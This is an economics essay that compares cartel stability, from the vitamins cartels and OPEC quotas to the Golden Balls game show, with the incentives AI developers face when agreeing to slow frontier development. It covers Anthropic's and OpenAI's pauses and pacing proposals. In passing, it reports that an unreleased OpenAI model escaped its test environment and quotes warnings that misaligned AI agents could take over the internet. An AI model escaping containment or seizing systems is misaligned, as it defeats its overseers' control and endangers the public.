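*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. One in aluminium phosphide collapsed after eleven months, while the longest lasted 29 years. About 30% lasted less than five years and 23% more than ten. In the older samples that the 2006 survey covers, average duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years. Many business ventures do worse. According to the same survey, about 62% of new American firms leave their industry within five years.

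| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities intervened without an amnesty application | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Outside producers grew | 7 | 6.4 |
| Members cheated | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was the main cause of only six breakups, but that figure understates defection. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has offered automatic amnesty to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins. A firm that wants to leave a cartel can report its partners at the same time, so Levenstein and Suslow treat an amnesty application as a decision to defect. If we add the 17 amnesty cases to the six, defection ended 29% of the cartels for which they know the cause of the breakup. Some applicants may have wanted to continue colluding but feared that a partner would confess first.

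When the French company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over vitamins, it told the European authorities about one of its cartels but not about a more valuable one. The cartel it reported was in methionine, a feed additive, and had little effect on prices by then because Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join. The cartel it did not mention was in another chemical, methylglucamine, and its two members controlled the whole world market.

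In older studies, open quarrels appear to be a greater danger to cartels than secret cheating. Members often put up with a little cheating, but they can't continue without agreeing who gets what. In 19 detailed case studies covering 50 cartel episodes, cheating ended only three, while failure to agree on terms ended about a quarter and entry by outsiders just over a third. In four samples of international cartels from the 19th and 20th centuries, "cheating and disagreement" ended between 24% and 59%. Much of the difference probably arises because the studies of these four samples counted open quarrels over prices and shares together with secret cheating.

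How members handled deviations also mattered. A third of the 81 cartels had a rule for compensating members who sold less than their share. In any given year, these cartels were about 86% less likely than similar ones to break up from within. Members retaliated against a cheat in 19% of the cartels, and those were about four times as likely to break up from within. Retaliation may not have caused these breakups, because members probably retaliate when an agreement is already failing. Both estimates rest on only 32 breakups, but they suggest that a threat works best when members don't have to carry it out.

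A cartel was also more than three times as likely to break up from within when one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments. This fits the theory of repeated play, which predicts that a firm is less likely to keep cooperating when it may soon go bankrupt.

These figures cover only cartels that left a record. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) counts more than 500 that American authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, but nobody knows how many went undetected. The average duration could be too high if attempts that failed within weeks never attracted attention, or too low if the most disciplined cartels were never caught.

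A cartel's long life does not prove that its members kept their promises. Levenstein and Suslow generally date a cartel's end to when its members stopped trying to collude. Members of the organic peroxides cartel, which began in 1971, later disagreed about whether it had ended around 1992 or had only worked badly for a while.

### The vitamins cartels

In the summer of 1989, managers from Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc met in Basel and Zurich and agreed to stop competing in vitamins A and E. By the early 1990s, 21 manufacturers were fixing the prices of 16 products. *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy* (Connor, 2006) estimates that $26.9 billion of sales were affected in the 1990s. Roche, a Swiss drug company, made almost half of the world's bulk vitamins, and the members together controlled 93% of production.

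According to Igami and Sugaya's *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (2021), the heads of the vitamins divisions forecast the next year's demand each autumn and divided it in proportion to each firm's market share before the cartel. If they expected the world to buy 10,000 tonnes of a vitamin, a firm with a 30% share could sell 3,000. The managers of each vitamin then met every three months to compare sales.

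The firms could check these sales reports against government statistics on imports and exports, because most firms made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in their home country. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that was well above its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the firms that were below theirs.

Frequent checks make cooperation much easier. Igami and Sugaya use a discount factor of about 0.8 a year. With that factor, at most five equal firms could cooperate in the simple model above if cheating stayed hidden for a year. If firms discovered cheating after three months, the discount factor for each period would rise to about 0.95, and up to 18 firms could cooperate.

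Members threatened each other more often than they retaliated. According to BASF, the three European producers of vitamin C told Takeda, their Japanese partner, that they would leave the agreement unless Takeda reduced its sales. Takeda gave in. Igami and Sugaya found no full-blown price war in any of the vitamins during the 1990s, except when a cartel ended for good.

Six of the 16 cartels collapsed in 1994 or 1995. The other ten were still running smoothly when prosecution became imminent in 1999. Rhône-Poulenc applied for amnesty that January, and within two months Roche and BASF had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $725 million in fines.

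The products differed greatly in value, which allows a rough test of whether larger stakes make agreements more fragile. The six cartels that collapsed seem to be those for vitamin C and five B vitamins, since Connor blames Chinese competition for their early end. Vitamin C was the largest market for a single vitamin, with sales of $764 million a year. But the cartel for vitamin E, the second largest at $509 million, lasted until 1999, and four of the five B vitamins whose cartels collapsed had sales of less than $70 million each. The median market was worth about $67 million a year for the cartels that collapsed and $150 million for those that survived. Agreements over larger sums were therefore no more likely to fail, but this is weak evidence, because there were only 16 products and the cartels shared many of the same firms.

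Outside competition separates the two groups better. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, according to Levenstein and Suslow. More than 20 Chinese firms had entered the vitamin C market by 1995, and demand was weakening too. "When the future doesn't look so good, it's hard for collusion to survive," Sugaya says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*.

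Igami and Sugaya estimated what each firm would gain by selling above its quota for three months and then facing competition permanently. In vitamin C, cheating probably became more profitable than keeping the agreement at about the time the cartel collapsed. In vitamins A and E and beta carotene, keeping the agreement remained more profitable until 1999.

The model's match with the vitamin C cartel depends on the discount factor. With a value below 0.8, the model predicts that the cartel would have been unstable almost from the start, and a higher value makes it more stable throughout. The contrast between vitamin C and the other products is better evidence because Igami and Sugaya used the same discount factor for all of them.

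The members' cooperation harmed those outside the cartel. Igami and Sugaya estimate that the vitamin C cartel cost buyers $895 million between 1991 and 1995 but brought producers only $336 million. Connor concludes that even record fines were too small to deter the companies from colluding again.

### Oil quotas

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, first gave its members output quotas in 1982. Since 2016 it has coordinated with Russia, Kazakhstan and other exporters in a wider group, OPEC+. Levenstein and Suslow exclude OPEC from their survey because governments want economic stability and political influence as well as profit. No competition authority can break OPEC up, so its survival is not directly comparable with that of a private cartel.

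For much of 2025, Kazakhstan produced about 1.8 million barrels a day against a quota of about 1.5 million. At $70 a barrel, the extra 300,000 barrels were worth $21 million a day, or more than $7 billion a year. Suppose the extra barrels lowered the world price by 1%, or 70 cents. Kazakhstan would lose about $1 million a day on the oil it was entitled to sell. If its partners sold 40 million barrels a day, they would lose $28 million a day. Before production costs, Kazakhstan would gain about $20 million a day overall, but the group as a whole would be worse off.

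Overproduction of this kind has been common since the 1980s, and it has rarely led to open retaliation. Saudi Arabia, the largest exporter in OPEC, has at times compensated by producing less. In the first half of the 1980s, it cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 4 million while other members exceeded their quotas. Late in 1985 it stopped compensating and began to win back its customers. The price of oil fell by more than half within months, and in December 1986 the members agreed on new quotas.

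The two later price wars had different causes. In November 2014, OPEC refused to cut output despite falling prices, mainly to avoid losing more sales to American shale producers. Those producers had never agreed to a quota, so OPEC was responding to new competitors. The price fell from over $110 a barrel in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. In March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, Russia openly rejected a deeper cut. Saudi Arabia responded with discounts and higher output, and the price fell by about a quarter in a day. Five weeks later, the two countries and their partners agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply.

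In 2025, Saudi Arabia and seven partners raised output faster than planned. Many observers saw this partly as punishment for Kazakhstan and Iraq, which had repeatedly exceeded their quotas, but the eight countries also wanted to regain market share.

Only the 1986 price war, of the three, fits the theory of punishment at all closely, and Saudi Arabia had tolerated overproduction for years before it started. The agreement has outlasted much cheating and several breakdowns, partly because the Saudi government was willing to bear more than its share of the cuts. The simple model of equal firms leaves out this willingness.

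### Do agreements break when profits are unusually high?

Rotemberg and Saloner predict that cooperation weakens in booms, when today's profits are high compared with later ones. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter proposed a different explanation for price wars. In their model, firms cannot see how much their partners sell, so when prices fall, they cannot tell whether somebody cheated or customers are buying less. If firms never responded, cheating would be safe, so they start a price war whenever prices fall far enough, even if everyone has kept the agreement. Price wars therefore follow drops in demand that firms cannot observe directly.

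Porter tested this idea on the Joint Executive Committee, a 19th-century American railway cartel. His data show fairly conclusively that the railways switched between cooperating and competing, but not why. In Green and Porter's theory, the price wars deterred cheating, whereas the economist Paul MacAvoy thought the railways really had cheated and their cartels had failed.

Levenstein and Suslow report several findings that support Rotemberg and Saloner. American car makers seem to have avoided competition in 1954 and 1956 but not in 1955, a boom year. Before the First World War, successful German firms tired of cartel restrictions when prosperity returned. In American highway construction, average bids fell when employment rose.

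However, Andrew Dick found that legal American export cartels were more likely to end during downturns that firms could foresee, which neither theory predicts. This might happen if strong demand tends to last, because firms then expect the highest future profits during a boom. Unexpected drops in demand did increase competition among American steel makers in the 1930s, as Green and Porter would expect, but only slightly. American sugar refiners ignored or matched most violations instead of starting price wars.

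The study of 81 cartels tested four measures of the world economy and found no clear effect on breakups. Breakups were slightly more common when world output was above its trend, as Rotemberg and Saloner would predict. However, they also seemed more common during American recessions, and chance could explain either result.

This is a poor test of both theories, because neither says that a cartel must dissolve. In Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, firms may just lower their prices in a boom, and Green and Porter expect price wars to end. World output is also a crude measure of demand for a single product such as graphite electrodes. Studies of prices are more relevant, and Levenstein and Suslow cite two that support Rotemberg and Saloner in industries where firms may have colluded without an explicit agreement.

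Ordinary booms may also be too small to make cheating profitable. In the simple model, if four equal firms have a discount factor of 0.8 a year and check on each other every quarter, one exceptional quarter would have to be almost six times as profitable as usual before cheating was worthwhile. If they could detect cheating only after a year, a year one-third more profitable than usual would be enough. Firms that monitor each other closely can therefore resist much larger temptations, provided that normal business resumes afterwards. Members expected it to resume in all these cases, so cartels and oil quotas offer almost no evidence about cooperation when winning the prize would end the competition, as AI developers may expect in their case.

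## AI developers: the size of the prize and the record so far

AI developers who slow down because their rivals do would be cooperating at stakes thousands of times larger than any television jackpot. They would also lack the assurance of future business that helped cartels last.

### Projecting *Golden Balls* to a billion

A billion dollars is some 5,700 times the largest jackpot on *Golden Balls*, which was worth about $175,000.

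In the models that van den Assem and colleagues fitted, splitting falls by 4.3 to 4.9 percentage points each time the jackpot is multiplied by about 2.7 (a rise of one in its natural logarithm). A straight line through the data puts the split rate at roughly 48% for a jackpot of £10,000. If the rate kept falling by 4.8 points per step, it would reach zero at about £220 million. The fitted models are probit models, whose curve flattens near zero, so they predict that a few people would still split at £1 billion.

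Another way is to extend the plateau of about 45% at larger jackpots.

| Jackpot | Straight line | Probit curve | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 37% | 37% | 45% |
| £1 million | 26% | 27% | 45% |
| £100 million | 4% | 12% | 45% |
| £1 billion | 0% | 8% | 45% |

We can't tell from the data which projection is right. At £100,000 they differ by only 8 percentage points, half the margin of error for the largest jackpots. The trend above £1,500 is uncertain by about 10 points either way for each tenfold increase in the jackpot. £1 billion is five tenfold increases above £10,000, so the margin there is about 50 points either way. A split rate of 45% at £10,000 is therefore compatible with almost any rate at £1 billion.

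### What Anthropic has at stake

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient example because it published detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, 1,127% more than a year before, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one, and has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. That commitment equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to media reports cited in the Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

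Relative to income, these sums are closer to the stakes in the experiments than they look. Anthropic takes in a billion dollars every five or six days. A British worker on median pay when *Golden Balls* was on television earned about £300 over the same number of days, and finalists usually split jackpots of that size. The whole company, however, is worth 22 to 29 years of revenue at the current rate, while the largest jackpot was worth about five years of median earnings. Revenue also overstates a company's income when it is making a loss.

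Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has told investors its products could address a market of $30 trillion. Compared with that, a few billion dollars could be "big peanuts", like the jackpots of a few hundred pounds that finalists were willing to share. A developer might therefore readily accept a delay costing billions, but this would be weak evidence of how it would act if the whole market were at stake.

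### The price of a 60-to-90-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to make developers wait before they use a powerful new model to help build the next one. He has proposed 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models at an increasing pace.

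If Anthropic earned nothing for 60 to 90 days, it would lose $11 billion to $17 billion at the third quarter's rate of $184 million a day. That overstates the immediate loss, because a wait on research would not stop the company from selling its existing models. The loss would come later, as better models reached customers behind schedule.

Over the past year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by an average of $3.9 billion each quarter. If it kept growing by that amount and a wait postponed all of this growth, a 60-day wait would lower revenue in each later quarter by about $2.5 billion, and a 90-day wait by about $3.8 billion. Over the first year, the loss would be roughly $10 billion to $15 billion. The true figure could be lower, since some growth comes from new customers for existing models, or much higher if a competitor doesn't wait and takes customers in the meantime.

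A loss of $10 billion to $15 billion from waiting is 15% to 22% of a year's revenue, but only 0.5% to 1% of the company's reported target valuation. The loss would recur with each such model. A developer that trained three a year and waited 60 days each time would spend about half the year waiting.

### When the dilemma becomes another game

Whether waiting pays depends much more on what a lead is worth and how dangerous racing is. Suppose two companies split a $3 trillion market equally, so each is worth $1,500 billion, and waiting costs a company $15 billion. If only one company races, it takes $150 billion of the other's value when the lead is small, and all of it when the lead is decisive. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would make both companies worthless. The risks below are invented, and each payoff is your company's average value in billions of dollars.

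| Lead | Risk if one races / both race | Both wait | You race, rival waits | You wait, rival races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% / 10% | 1,485 | 1,568 | 1,268 | 1,350 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Decisive | 5% / 10% | 1,485 | 2,850 | 0 | 1,350 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Decisive | 55% / 60% | 1,485 | 1,350 | 0 | 600 | Stag hunt |
| Small | 5% / 40% | 1,485 | 1,568 | 1,268 | 900 | Chicken |

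When the risk is low, a company that races while its rival waits gains $1,365 billion if the lead is decisive, compared with $83 billion if it is not. A decisive lead also leaves the rival no later round in which to retaliate, which removes the threat that holds cartels together. With more than two companies, the temptation to race would be even greater, because each would have a smaller share to lose and more to win.

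If racing is dangerous enough, even a selfish company prefers to wait if its rival does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. In the example, a company earns $135 billion more by waiting if its rival waits, but $600 billion less if its rival races. It should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 82%. A company in this position that says "we will slow down if you do" is describing its own interest, but it needs good evidence about what its rival will do.

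In a game of chicken, the same offer to slow down makes little sense. Mutual racing is so dangerous that a company does better to wait if it expects its rival to race. If it expects its rival to wait, it does better to race. Each company therefore wants to convince the other that it will race whatever happens, so a rival may exploit an offer to slow down.

Amodei seems to think the risks are high. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion, a wait costing $15 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an attack by 5 percentage points. But the company would bear the cost of waiting, while most of the damage would fall on other people.

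The table counts only what the companies lose, so it leaves out this gap between private and public losses. A company that ignores everyone else's losses may face a prisoner's dilemma, even if counting those losses would make the game a stag hunt. Legal liability narrows the gap, and Amodei opposes weakening liability, but a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns. Its managers may still take a catastrophe more seriously than the company's financial losses alone would warrant, because they would have to live through it too.

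### How developers differ from the people in experiments

Few companies can train the most capable models, and they know each other well. They face the same competitors with each new generation of models, which should make cooperation easier than among strangers who play once. They can also talk for months, while contestants on *Golden Balls* had about a minute.

To agree on limits, however, developers need to be able to check that the others are keeping to them. Amodei says the key to verifying any commitment to slow down is to have outside evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators would let developers check on each other, as trade statistics did for members of the vitamin cartel. Breaches would need to be detected quickly because, by Amodei's account, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the others took three months to discover that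 one company had broken an agreement, that company might already have doubled its lead.

Competition law is another obstacle, though it doesn't restrict what participants in an experiment can promise each other. Companies that jointly agree to hold back their products risk looking like a cartel, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

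Companies outside an agreement may threaten it more than companies that cheat on it. Chinese competition helped end several of the vitamin cartels, and Chinese AI developers could likewise gain from an agreement among American ones. Amodei's plan therefore includes trying to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

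Organisations make these decisions, and in experiments groups usually defect more often than individuals. Unlike a contestant who shares a jackpot, an executive who slows a company down gives up money that belongs mostly to shareholders, and may feel obliged not to. Anthropic's legal form loosens that obligation somewhat. The company is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

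Anthropic's spending commitments make cooperation harder to sustain. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing has to grow quickly to pay for it, and if it falls behind, it may not survive long enough to benefit from cooperation. Cartels were more likely to break up when a member could not cover its interest payments. Anthropic is not known to be in that position, but it is less able to wait than a company with steady profits and no such commitments.

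### Conditional offers

The conditions about rivals in developers' written policies mostly concern when a company may take fewer precautions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. That is slightly more cooperative than most conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment, who gave slightly less than the people they were matching.

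Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short. The version adopted in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it is leading the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant. A leader can delay for less time than its lead and still be ahead, so the first condition protects Anthropic from exploitation. But if two companies made the same promise and each believed the other was ahead, neither would slow down.

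Employees called for a joint slowdown before the chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The letter is evidence of what many employees want, but they don't decide when a company trains its next model.

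*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Amodei published his first essay on pacing a day or two later. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, responded favourably, and Axios also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that shifting attention to safety would be worth the cost.

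Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but limits on the pace of progress would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is true only if the others slow down too.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar offer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and that each developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a threshold. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much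 smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or state what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Until developers agree on specific limits, none of them can show that it would keep to them.

Support for a binding law is weak evidence of conditional cooperation for another reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, even two entirely selfish players would rather both cooperate than both defect, so each would vote for a law that forced them both to cooperate. Someone who wants such a law might still defect without one. That may make a law the better solution, but a developer's support for it doesn't show whether the developer would cooperate with only a rival's promise to rely on.

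A leading company may also have a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, objected that it would be convenient for Anthropic, which was already earning billions, if its competitors paused. Karpf similarly argues that companies competing for customers and investors should not regulate themselves, least of all under the guidance of the one that is winning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". These objections are partly persuasive against proposals that would bind every company, but they don't explain why a leader would delay its own models while its rivals carried on.

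### What developers have given up

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. The table compares these slowdowns with the larger steps the two companies have proposed. The cost estimates use the same assumptions as those for the 60-to-90-day wait.

| Developer | Step | Depends on others? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | No | Unknown |
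| Anthropic | Delayed training its next models by at least six weeks | No | Up to about $7 billion in the first year |
| Anthropic | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | No | Up to about $2.4 billion in the first year for each wait |
| Anthropic | Proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes | About $10 billion to $15 billion in the first year for each wait |
| OpenAI | Proposed shared limits on capability | Yes | None until developers agree on a limit |

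OpenAI acted first, pausing its frontier training in August 2026 and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

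They gave no figure for that cost, and it may have been smaller than it appears. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position can serve paying customers with some of the computers freed by a training pause. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after its statement on slowing down. Because its own model had just escaped, it had strong reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The pause is therefore better evidence that a developer will respond to an alarming incident than that it will cooperate with competitors.

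Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in that way. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which postponed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers.

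Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, and it did not make them conditional on anyone else doing the same. In the language of the experiments, it moved first and cooperated. It announced the delay only at the end of November, so whether its rivals will reciprocate is still unknown. One discouraging early sign came the day before the announcement, when Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models, the kind of progress Amodei wants to slow.

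Investors did not seem to object. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion, that added $120 billion to its value, far more than the delay could plausibly cost in a year. But the price was already volatile, as the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 a week earlier. Investors may also have liked the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. If investors reward restraint, developers will find it easier to slow down, but their restraint will be weaker evidence that they would accept a real loss.

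Amodei argues that safety can help a company compete. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff because of it and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. Because this changes the payoffs instead of relying on goodwill, it could survive at high stakes, provided that the recruits are worth more to a company than whatever it gives up by adopting the practice. It is much less likely to persuade a company to give up a decisive lead.

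In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race to build more capable AI, and that its safety standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses by doing so, and sometimes doesn't. Conditional cooperators whose choices depend on how much they stand to lose would behave this way, but so would a company that makes mistakes.

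Another critic, Jeremy Howard, proposed a harder test for companies that say they want a slowdown (quoted in Willison, 2026). The developer with the best model would stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else use it. Howard thinks the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. This is not quite right, because another developer could use the model to overtake the leader. But each new leader would then have to stop in turn, and no company would have to trust its rivals' promises before acting. Howard himself would rather open up AI research than slow it down. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards the rule he proposed.

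The length of that wait also gives a rough measure of how far Anthropic's restraint depends on others. Amodei has in effect filled in two entries of a contribution table like the one in the Zurich experiment, with 14 days if no other developer has to wait and 60 to 90 days if they all do. Anthropic will therefore wait roughly a sixth to a quarter as long on its own as it proposes that every developer should. He calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, so this fraction could change. The 60 to 90 days are also only a proposal, whereas the Zurich students knew that their entries might determine what they paid.

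Anthropic will face a harder choice in January, when it decides whether to extend its training delay. It has said that it will do so if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, but each further week will set it back more if its rivals have kept training.
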